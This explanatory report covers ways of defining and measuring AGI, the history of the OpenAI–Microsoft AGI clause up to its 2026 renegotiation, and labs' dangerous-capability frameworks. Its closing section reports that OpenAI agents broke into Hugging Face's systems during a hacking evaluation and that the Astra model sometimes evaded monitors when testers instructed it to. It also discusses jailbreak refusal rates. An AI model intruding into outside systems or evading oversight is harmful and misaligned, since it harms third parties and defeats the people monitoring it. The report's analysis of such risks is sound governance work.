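Wired saw a draft dated September 2024. At Level 1, a system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. At Level 2, it can do more complex tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The researchers put most of OpenAI's models of the time at Level 1, with some approaching Level 2. They considered "AGI" too vague and binary a term, so they deliberately gave no single definition of it and described a spectrum of increasingly general and capable systems. They also discussed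 how each level might affect jobs, education, science and politics.

OpenAI's position was awkward because its main commercial contract depended on a binary test for AGI. A contract could have named one of the five levels as the line, but OpenAI's own researchers had declined to say which one was AGI.

### Test batteries

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human ability tests. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

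GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning on new problems, and 4 for working memory. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and retain it in a later session.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. An AI with 90% on processing speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still earns nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. This is a good objection, but it applies more to the scores than to the line between pre-AGI and AGI. A system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%, whatever the weights. The weights would matter if a contract set a lower, more practical threshold. A system with full marks elsewhere and no long-term memory storage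 would get 90%, so a contract with a 90% threshold would also need a minimum mark for each domain.

An outsider could run this battery in reasonable time, which makes it attractive for a contract. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe many of the tasks in public, so a developer that wanted to pass could train for them. To supplement the tasks, testers may add the best evaluations available at the time. That makes cheating harder, but it gives the testers discretion, and billions of dollars might depend on their choices.

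The battery also has little to do with OpenAI's reasons for withholding AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure neither economically valuable know-how nor the likely extent of automation. Their auditory processing section, for example, includes the ability to keep a musical beat, but a system could be extremely dangerous or profitable without it.

The 2025 battery also leaves out physical skills. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the battery paper's co-authors, proposed in 2022 that a single system should succeed at three or more of five tasks. One was a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. A robot could get credit for making the coffee under Marcus's test, but not under the 2025 battery.

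### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a different kind of measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then try each task several times. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. Task length here is the time a person takes, and the AI is usually several times faster.

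A simple version of the curve is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours, and let k be 1 for simplicity. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of only 24 minutes. Two companies could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether this model can do a week's work, unless their contract specified how reliable it had to be.

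This measure suits a contract because METR keeps many of its tasks private, so developers cannot easily train on them, its reviewers look for cases where a model has cheated, and a full evaluation takes one or two weeks. The main practical problem is running out of hard tasks. According to a notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

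METR also warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in any job. Its human testers start each task with little background, like new employees, whereas experienced staff can do much more in eight hours because they know their employer's systems. Its tasks also have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, unlike most jobs. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a METR study that looked beyond software, found that horizons vary a great deal between fields. A contract based on task length would therefore have to specify the kind of task too.

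### Replacing AI researchers

The last candidate is the most closely tied to the reason for withholding AGI, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers could set off the hard takeoff that worried Sutskever. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

A contract would need to distinguish AI that replaces researchers from AI that speeds them up. If AI removes a fraction f of the time a project takes, the project goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Removing half the time doubles the speed, and removing 90% makes it ten times as fast, but people still have to do the remaining work. A laboratory can therefore report a large speedup while still depending entirely on its staff. Computing power may also limit its progress, because experiments need chips however fast the researchers think.

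METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how an outsider might measure the speed-up. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and compared the models only with each other, so it cannot show how close either is to working alone.

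The best evidence is inside the laboratories, and they have good reasons not to share it. METR got unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty with Microsoft, because to show that its AI could replace researchers, it might have had to reveal research methods it wanted to keep secret. An independent referee bound to secrecy could help, but Microsoft would then have to accept losing its licence because of evidence it could not see.

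### Where the tests disagree in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 pass some versions of these tests and fail others.

| Test | Have the strongest models passed? |
|---|---|
| Charter, by share of all wages | No |
| Charter, by number of non-physical tasks | Possibly |
| $100 billion in profit already earned | No |
| $100 billion in profit that investors expect | Probably |
| Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale | Disputable |
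| 100% on the battery of cognitive tests | No for GPT-5 in 2025; later models need new tests |
| Week-long tasks in METR's suite | Yes |
| Week-long tasks in ordinary work at an AI company | No |
| Replacing AI researchers | Probably not |

The two profit tests differ greatly. OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars a year in 2025, so it cannot be near $100 billion in total profit. But the restructuring that October valued the company at about $500 billion, and investors who accept that price presumably expect it to earn far more than $100 billion eventually. Some of those profits would come from systems that OpenAI has not built yet, and lawyers would argue about whether to count them.

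Task length produces the widest disagreement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months.

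Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own employees' work. Extrapolating METR's trend, Naam estimated that the best models have a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam found this to be 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

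The comparison is rough. Naam's 26.7 hours comes from a general index of capability, not a METR measurement. Naam also acknowledges that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of its rivals'. But even if the internal figures are ten times too low, the correct figures would still be under two and a half hours, far short of a working week.

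Other evidence from real work supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some of METR's November tests depended on judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

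These results explain why Competent AGI is disputable. The best models are well above the median professional at many tasks with checkable answers and below the median at many tasks that need judgement, so whether they are competent at "most" cognitive tasks depends on how many tasks of each kind are counted. Whether they meet the Charter definition depends on the same count if the definition leaves out physical work. If it includes physical work and wages are the measure, they much more clearly fall short, because a language model cannot lay bricks or turn a patient over in bed.

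METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that it probably could not fully automate AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, METR's later study of Anthropic found that AI might be making progress there about twice as fast. By the formula above, progress would be twice as fast if AI halved the time each project takes.

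AI could remain better at checkable tasks than at judgement for some time. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can mark the answer, and much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was right.

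### Can a contract draw a line through a range?

This supports the view that AGI is a range with no single crossing point. A system can be superhuman at mathematics for years before it is a passable manager, and there is no day in between when it becomes general. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI. Aguilera Briones adds that better evidence will not end the disagreement, because people who choose different definitions care about different things.

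The law often sets cutoffs for things that change gradually. People mature over years, but the law still needs an age of majority, and eighteen works well enough. Two companies could likewise agree that, between them, AGI means a score of 95% on a certain test, whether or not philosophers would accept that definition.

Insurers have used numerical triggers for events that are hard to define, but a clear line can still be in the wrong place. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds had triggers that included the number of deaths and the number of countries affected. An outside firm could check them, but the bonds did not pay out until April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had declared Covid-19 a pandemic.

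An arbitrary line also needs a precise measurement, and AI capability can't be measured as precisely as a person's age. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If a contract had set the AGI threshold at 40 hours, OpenAI and Microsoft could have spent over a year arguing about whether a model had reached it, with both citing the same test. METR has since added longer tasks, which should narrow the interval, but models will presumably become too capable for those too.

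A contract can fix a line, but the line would be hard to enforce if all the terms changed at once when a system crossed it. The parties could lower the stakes by using several thresholds, with the partner losing access to new research methods at one and to new models at another. The best compromise for the test would probably be long research tasks that the developer has never seen, marked by outside experts. These tasks measure something close to the ability that matters most, and an outsider can run them without seeing the developer's secrets.

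The simplest arbitrary line is a date, which is easy to check and hard to game. A cap on training compute would be almost as easy to verify. Neither measures what a system can do, but OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose dates. Under the terms they announced in April 2026, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

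## Who could declare AGI, and how the clause was bargained away

Before OpenAI and Microsoft settled on dates, someone had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. A vague definition causes less trouble if both sides know in advance who will decide. At first, that was OpenAI's board, and OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They accepted losing access to AGI, which they did not expect to exist, in return for technology they could sell.

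The 2023 agreement added the "sufficient AGI" test, which depended on profit. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any claim by OpenAI that it had passed the test. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI under the Charter's definition without anyone else's approval. Microsoft would then lose access to the AGI system and the revenue from it, but keep the earlier models.

Public accounts do not explain how the two tests worked together. If Microsoft lost its rights only when OpenAI passed both, Microsoft had a veto and the board's declaration was mostly symbolic. Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI alone could decide, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. That fear makes little sense if Microsoft had a veto, so the board could probably end at least some of Microsoft's rights alone.

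Microsoft, which had the most to lose from an AGI declaration, had some influence over who sat on the board that could make one. In the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Nadella acknowledged messages from the November 2023 crisis in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, California Insider reported. He said he had mostly suggested general business leaders because he didn't think "the challenge was safety". OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

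In October 2025 the two companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They did not announce who would choose the experts, which test the panel would apply, how long it could take or what evidence it would see. They also gave no sign that anyone other than OpenAI could start the process. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

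### What a declaration was worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the clause affected each side under the terms in force before October 2025. Suppose the licence has five years left. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, $8 billion a year, and Microsoft makes another $12 billion a year in profit from products that need OpenAI's newest models. If Microsoft lost those models, OpenAI would gain $6 billion of that yearly profit and other companies would gain the rest.

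An early declaration, with five years left, would then cost Microsoft 5 × (8 + 12) = $100 billion and earn OpenAI 5 × (8 + 6) = $70 billion, if the courts upheld it. A late declaration, with one year left, would cost Microsoft $20 billion and earn OpenAI $14 billion.

Microsoft would certainly fight a declaration of AGI. The dispute would frighten investors and might interrupt OpenAI's supply of computing power, so we can assume it would cost each side $25 billion if it started early and $5 billion if it started late. We also assume that an early declaration has a 20% chance of standing, because the system would be weaker, and a late one has an 80% chance.

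| | Early declaration | Late declaration | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gain if it stands | $70 billion | $14 billion | – |
| Microsoft's loss if it stands | $100 billion | $20 billion | – |
| Chance that it stands | 20% | 80% | – |
| Cost of the dispute to each side | $25 billion | $5 billion | – |
| OpenAI's expected result | −$11 billion | +$6.2 billion | 0 |
| Microsoft's expected result | −$45 billion | −$21 billion | 0 |

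On these numbers OpenAI should wait. But Microsoft can't be sure that it will, because OpenAI's directors may be more optimistic about winning in court or care more about the mission than the money. If they think the chance of winning is above 25 ÷ 70, or about 36%, they would expect to gain more by declaring early than by waiting.

If Microsoft puts the chance of an early declaration at one in four, and otherwise expects a late one, its expected loss is 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 21 = $27 billion. It should be willing to pay anything less than that to remove the clause, and OpenAI should accept anything more than the $6.2 billion it expects from waiting. Both would gain from any price in the wide range between those figures, so OpenAI could get more by selling the clause than by using it.

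OpenAI's bargaining position depended on how plausible an AGI declaration looked. In the example, raising the chance of success in court from 20% to 40% would turn an early declaration from an $11 billion loss into a $3 billion gain.

### The dispute in 2025

In February 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A few months later, the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI if a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software by itself, became better than an advanced human programmer.

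Such an agent would not have met the Charter's definition on any natural reading. Programming is one occupation, and in the invented town used earlier to test the definition, programmers earn only about 16% of all wages. But OpenAI might not have had to persuade a judge that the agent was AGI. When a contract leaves a decision to one party, American courts usually ask whether that party decided honestly and are reluctant to substitute their own view. Microsoft's lawyers would have had to show that the directors did not believe their own declaration. Minutes of a meeting about using the clause in a negotiation would have been good evidence for Microsoft.

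OpenAI had a clear financial reason to leave its paper on five levels of AI capability unpublished. If it had published its researchers' modest ratings of its models and then declared AGI a year later, Microsoft could have quoted those ratings in court. Wired reported that people familiar with the paper had heard the Microsoft agreement mentioned as an obstacle to publishing it. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the partnership, and described it as an early attempt at classification, not a scientific paper. Wired's report is plausible but far from proven, because its sources were anonymous and companies abandon drafts for many reasons.

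Microsoft also had leverage. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose and can issue ordinary shares. Nolan described the nearly year-long negotiations with Microsoft as the main obstacle. SoftBank, Thrive and other investors had promised money that depended on the restructuring. Microsoft could therefore threaten OpenAI's funding within months, whereas OpenAI's threat to declare AGI had no certain date.

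The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, as Windows Central reported, and a binding agreement the following month.

### What changed in October 2025

The table sets out Microsoft's position at four dates. "Not reported" means that press accounts of the contract have not covered the point.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Pre-AGI only | Pre-AGI only, through 2030 | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032 |
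| Research methods | Pre-AGI know-how | Pre-AGI know-how, through 2030 | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not disclosed |
| Exclusivity | Preferred commercial partner and exclusive cloud provider | Exclusive licence; API only on Azure | Exclusive licence and API only on Azure, both until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI's products normally ship first on Azure |
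| Revenue share | Not reported | Reportedly 20% in each direction | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Freedom to build AGI | Not reported | Barred, with a limit on model size | Free, but with computing thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology | No new limit announced; fate of the thresholds not disclosed |

The October 2025 agreement removed the most important consequence of declaring AGI. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, and that those rights now covered post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", which it did not define.

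A declaration would still have ended the exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to host the API and, once the panel had agreed, the revenue share. In the invented example, Microsoft would keep the $12 billion a year from its own products, so an early declaration would cost it $40 billion in lost revenue share instead of $100 billion, ignoring the value of exclusivity. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI by then, so its shares could gain up to 27 cents for every dollar OpenAI no longer paid it, reducing the loss to about $29 billion.

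For OpenAI, a declaration of AGI now had much more to do with money than with who controlled the technology. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, ending the payments would have raised what it kept from 80 cents of every dollar to the full dollar, an increase of 25%. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to want AGI declared, and it explains why Microsoft wanted outside experts to check any declaration.

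Part of the old exclusion survived. Microsoft's right to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, and OpenAI counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. OpenAI could have built an AGI, used it privately to do AI research, and refused to share it with Microsoft once the panel verified it as AGI. In a hard takeoff, that private system would be the one that mattered. Microsoft would have gained rights to it only if OpenAI turned it into a product.

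Nolan read this part differently and wrote that Microsoft would not get the weights of research models at all. OpenAI's wording seems to support temporary access, since it lists those models among the things Microsoft had rights to until AGI or 2030. The full contract might settle the question either way.

A declaration would also have helped Microsoft by removing the computing thresholds on its use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI, just when OpenAI had the most reason to worry about a competitor. The thresholds were already loose, since they were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

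Microsoft seems to have got the better deal. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had given up exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, which it was struggling to provide, and gained long-term access to the technology. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, OpenAI got its restructuring, the money that depended on the restructuring, and more freedom to work with other companies and release open-weight models. Most of these gains helped OpenAI as a business. The clearest benefit to the public was a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to health research and to helping society cope with AI.

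### The end of the clause in April 2026

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, it published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their relationship had not changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it stayed the same (OpenAI, 2026). The revenue share also covered sales through other cloud providers.

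The arrangement lasted two more months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud set off the new negotiation, which was the last over the AGI clause. Microsoft was concerned that the plan could breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally.

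OpenAI (2026) announced the result on April 27. It could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, which The Decoder put at 20%. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 however its technology progressed, but the total was now capped.

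OpenAI thus gave up its last big financial reward for declaring AGI, and Microsoft gave up the exclusivity that a declaration would have ended. Nadella has argued that Microsoft can do well without exclusivity. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* explains that it can still build OpenAI's models into Azure, Windows, its Copilot assistants and its security tools.

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder came to the same conclusion. They are right about the licence and the payments, but the announcement leaves several questions open:

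- Does Microsoft still have access to OpenAI's research methods, and would AGI still end it?
- Does the expert panel still exist?
- Do the computing thresholds still apply to Microsoft?
- Must Microsoft still follow special safeguards when it uses post-AGI models?
- How large is the cap on OpenAI's payments?

Judging by what they have made public, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, but a small part of it may remain. They called the new deal an amended agreement, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change. If that happened here, a verified declaration of AGI could still cut off Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030, including any models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The companies may equally have deleted those terms, since they said they wanted to simplify the partnership.

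OpenAI may have to answer some of these questions if it sells shares to the public. American securities rules generally require a company to file its most important contracts, although it can redact some sensitive details. OpenAI confidentially submitted its registration document to the securities regulator in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Microsoft was still receiving a fifth of OpenAI's revenue that month, and *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) listed this revenue share among the company's structural problems, along with thin margins and continuing losses. By late October, the listing had moved to 2027, according to the technology newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have announced another change to the agreement by early December 2026.

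### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk tried to get a court to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which its board had not done. In his first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in early 2024, he argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and asked for a ruling that Microsoft's licence did not cover it. He withdrew the case that June, before the court ruled on the question. He sued again in federal court a few months after the first filing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

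Musk's best evidence came from a group of Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 in 2023 and written that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. He quoted them in a complaint that HackerNoon reposted. He also pointed out that OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI. The board had made no such finding, so Microsoft kept its access.

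The claim about GPT-4 was weak. The researchers had called the model incomplete, and it later scored only 27% on the cognitive tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. It could discuss almost any job but could not do most jobs from start to finish. Musk also faced a legal difficulty because he was not a party to the licence. If Microsoft's rights depended on the board's decision, a judge would have had to replace the board's judgement with the court's, at the request of a former donor who was building a competing AI company.

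His point about incentives was better. In the payoff example, OpenAI gains from a declaration only if it can survive the dispute that follows. In early 2024 it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and it probably could not have survived such a dispute. A board in that position has a reason to put off the decision even if it suspects that the technology has reached AGI. The contract gave OpenAI the power to declare AGI but, as far as is known, did not require it to do so by any particular time.

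By the time the case reached a jury in 2026, Musk was instead arguing that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust (a duty to use donated money for the purpose its donors intended) and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. He wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed from their posts and the 2025 restructuring reversed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). A reversal could have reopened the October agreement, because Microsoft got its 27% stake through the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had himself discussed creating a for-profit company.

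On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but OPB reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

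The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may find it hard to win there because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune (2026). Musk publicly complained about the GPT-3 licence in September 2020, more than three years before his first lawsuit. Even a successful appeal would start with the deadline, so a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI is very unlikely.

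### Did the clause protect the mission?

One view is that the clause worked as OpenAI intended, because it gave the final decision to a nonprofit board that had no duty to make Microsoft richer. In 2023 the financial writer Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, imagined OpenAI building AGI, paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye". The investors would have "no legal recourse" because they had agreed to all of it. OpenAI gave up little for this right, which it obtained when Microsoft thought it would never matter. If courts would have deferred to an honest decision by the board, the Charter's vague definition might even have helped OpenAI, because Microsoft would have struggled to prove the board wrong.

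The opposing view is that OpenAI could never have enforced the clause. Microsoft owned the computers, had copies of the earlier models and could have hired the staff. It could also have kept OpenAI in court for years, while OpenAI needed new investment every few months. The events of November 2023 support this view. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's directors had the power to fire their chief executive, but they had to take Altman back within five days, after Microsoft and most of the staff had backed him. A board that could not uphold that decision would have struggled to take the company's most valuable technology away from the same partner.

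"Never" is probably too strong, though. OpenAI had more investors and cloud providers by 2026 than in 2023, so it could have survived a fight with Microsoft more easily. In a hard takeoff, it might also have had an AGI to help it, and a six-month lead might have been worth more than Microsoft's goodwill. The clause was most likely to work in the extreme case it was written for, and least likely to work if AI improved gradually and everyone could argue about when AGI had arrived.

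The clause gave OpenAI leverage, since Microsoft was willing to make concessions to be rid of it. But such a clause protects the mission only if the people who can invoke it refuse to bargain it away. OpenAI's leaders gave up the exclusion of post-AGI models in October 2025, when they needed Microsoft's consent to the restructuring, and most or all of what remained in April 2026, when they wanted to sell through Amazon. AGI looked far closer on both dates than in 2019, so they gave up the protection just as it was becoming relevant.

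## Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities

OpenAI also has release rules based on specific dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. These rules apply whether or not anyone has declared AGI. The company tests its new models for such abilities, and any model that has one needs extra safeguards before release. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

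A list of dangerous abilities is easier to work with than a single AGI threshold because nobody has to settle whether a model is generally intelligent. A developer can also block help with weapons while still selling help with programming. But a list can miss a danger nobody thought of.

### How a threshold works

The developer begins with a threat model, a description of how an AI system could cause a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if:

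- there is a plausible route from the ability to such harm
- testers can measure the ability
- the harm would be severe
- people could not already cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021
- it would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria.

The company then sets the thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

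Testing starts with automated evaluations, and human experts look more closely if the results are worrying or unclear. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people often find ways to improve a model's performance later.

Models also improve between tests, so Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous once it scores 80 points on some test, models gain 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months. A model can gain 15 points between tests, so the company needs an alert at 65 points or lower. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, it needs one at 50 or lower, and its staff will spend more time investigating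 models that are still harmless.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff choose safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and pass the case to whoever decides on the release. The table compares the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
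| What crossing a threshold requires | Set protections against weapons misuse; for automated research, stronger security and monitoring, and a delay only in some circumstances | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Safeguards and a written safety case before outside release, and before risky internal use of models that automate AI research |
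| Open weights | No separate rule | Testers should fine-tune the model before a release | Google may waive its security level if the benefits of release outweigh the risks |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An internal "governance function" |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A company can evidently withhold a model for reasons outside its framework.

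None of the three companies bans open weights above a threshold, but most of the safeguards they rely on stop working once somebody downloads the weights, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish the weights of a High model under its own rules. Google DeepMind's rules are more flexible. It can waive the protections against theft of the weights and, when judging the remaining risk, consider that other companies' models are equally capable and less well protected.

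OpenAI and Anthropic have similar provisions for when competitors are careless. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and find that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead if the main justification is the risk that rivals already pose.

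Outsiders have little say in any of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. A review of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found its governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

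OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported, and experts disagreed about whether the new version was an improvement. The old rule rated a model's risk after OpenAI had added safeguards, so it differed less from the new one than its stricter wording suggests.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, its highest threshold, in a coming model, Astra. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*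 (2026). In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI also slowed down because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).

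On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days later but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

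An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore also needs filters and a way to notice accounts that keep trying. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

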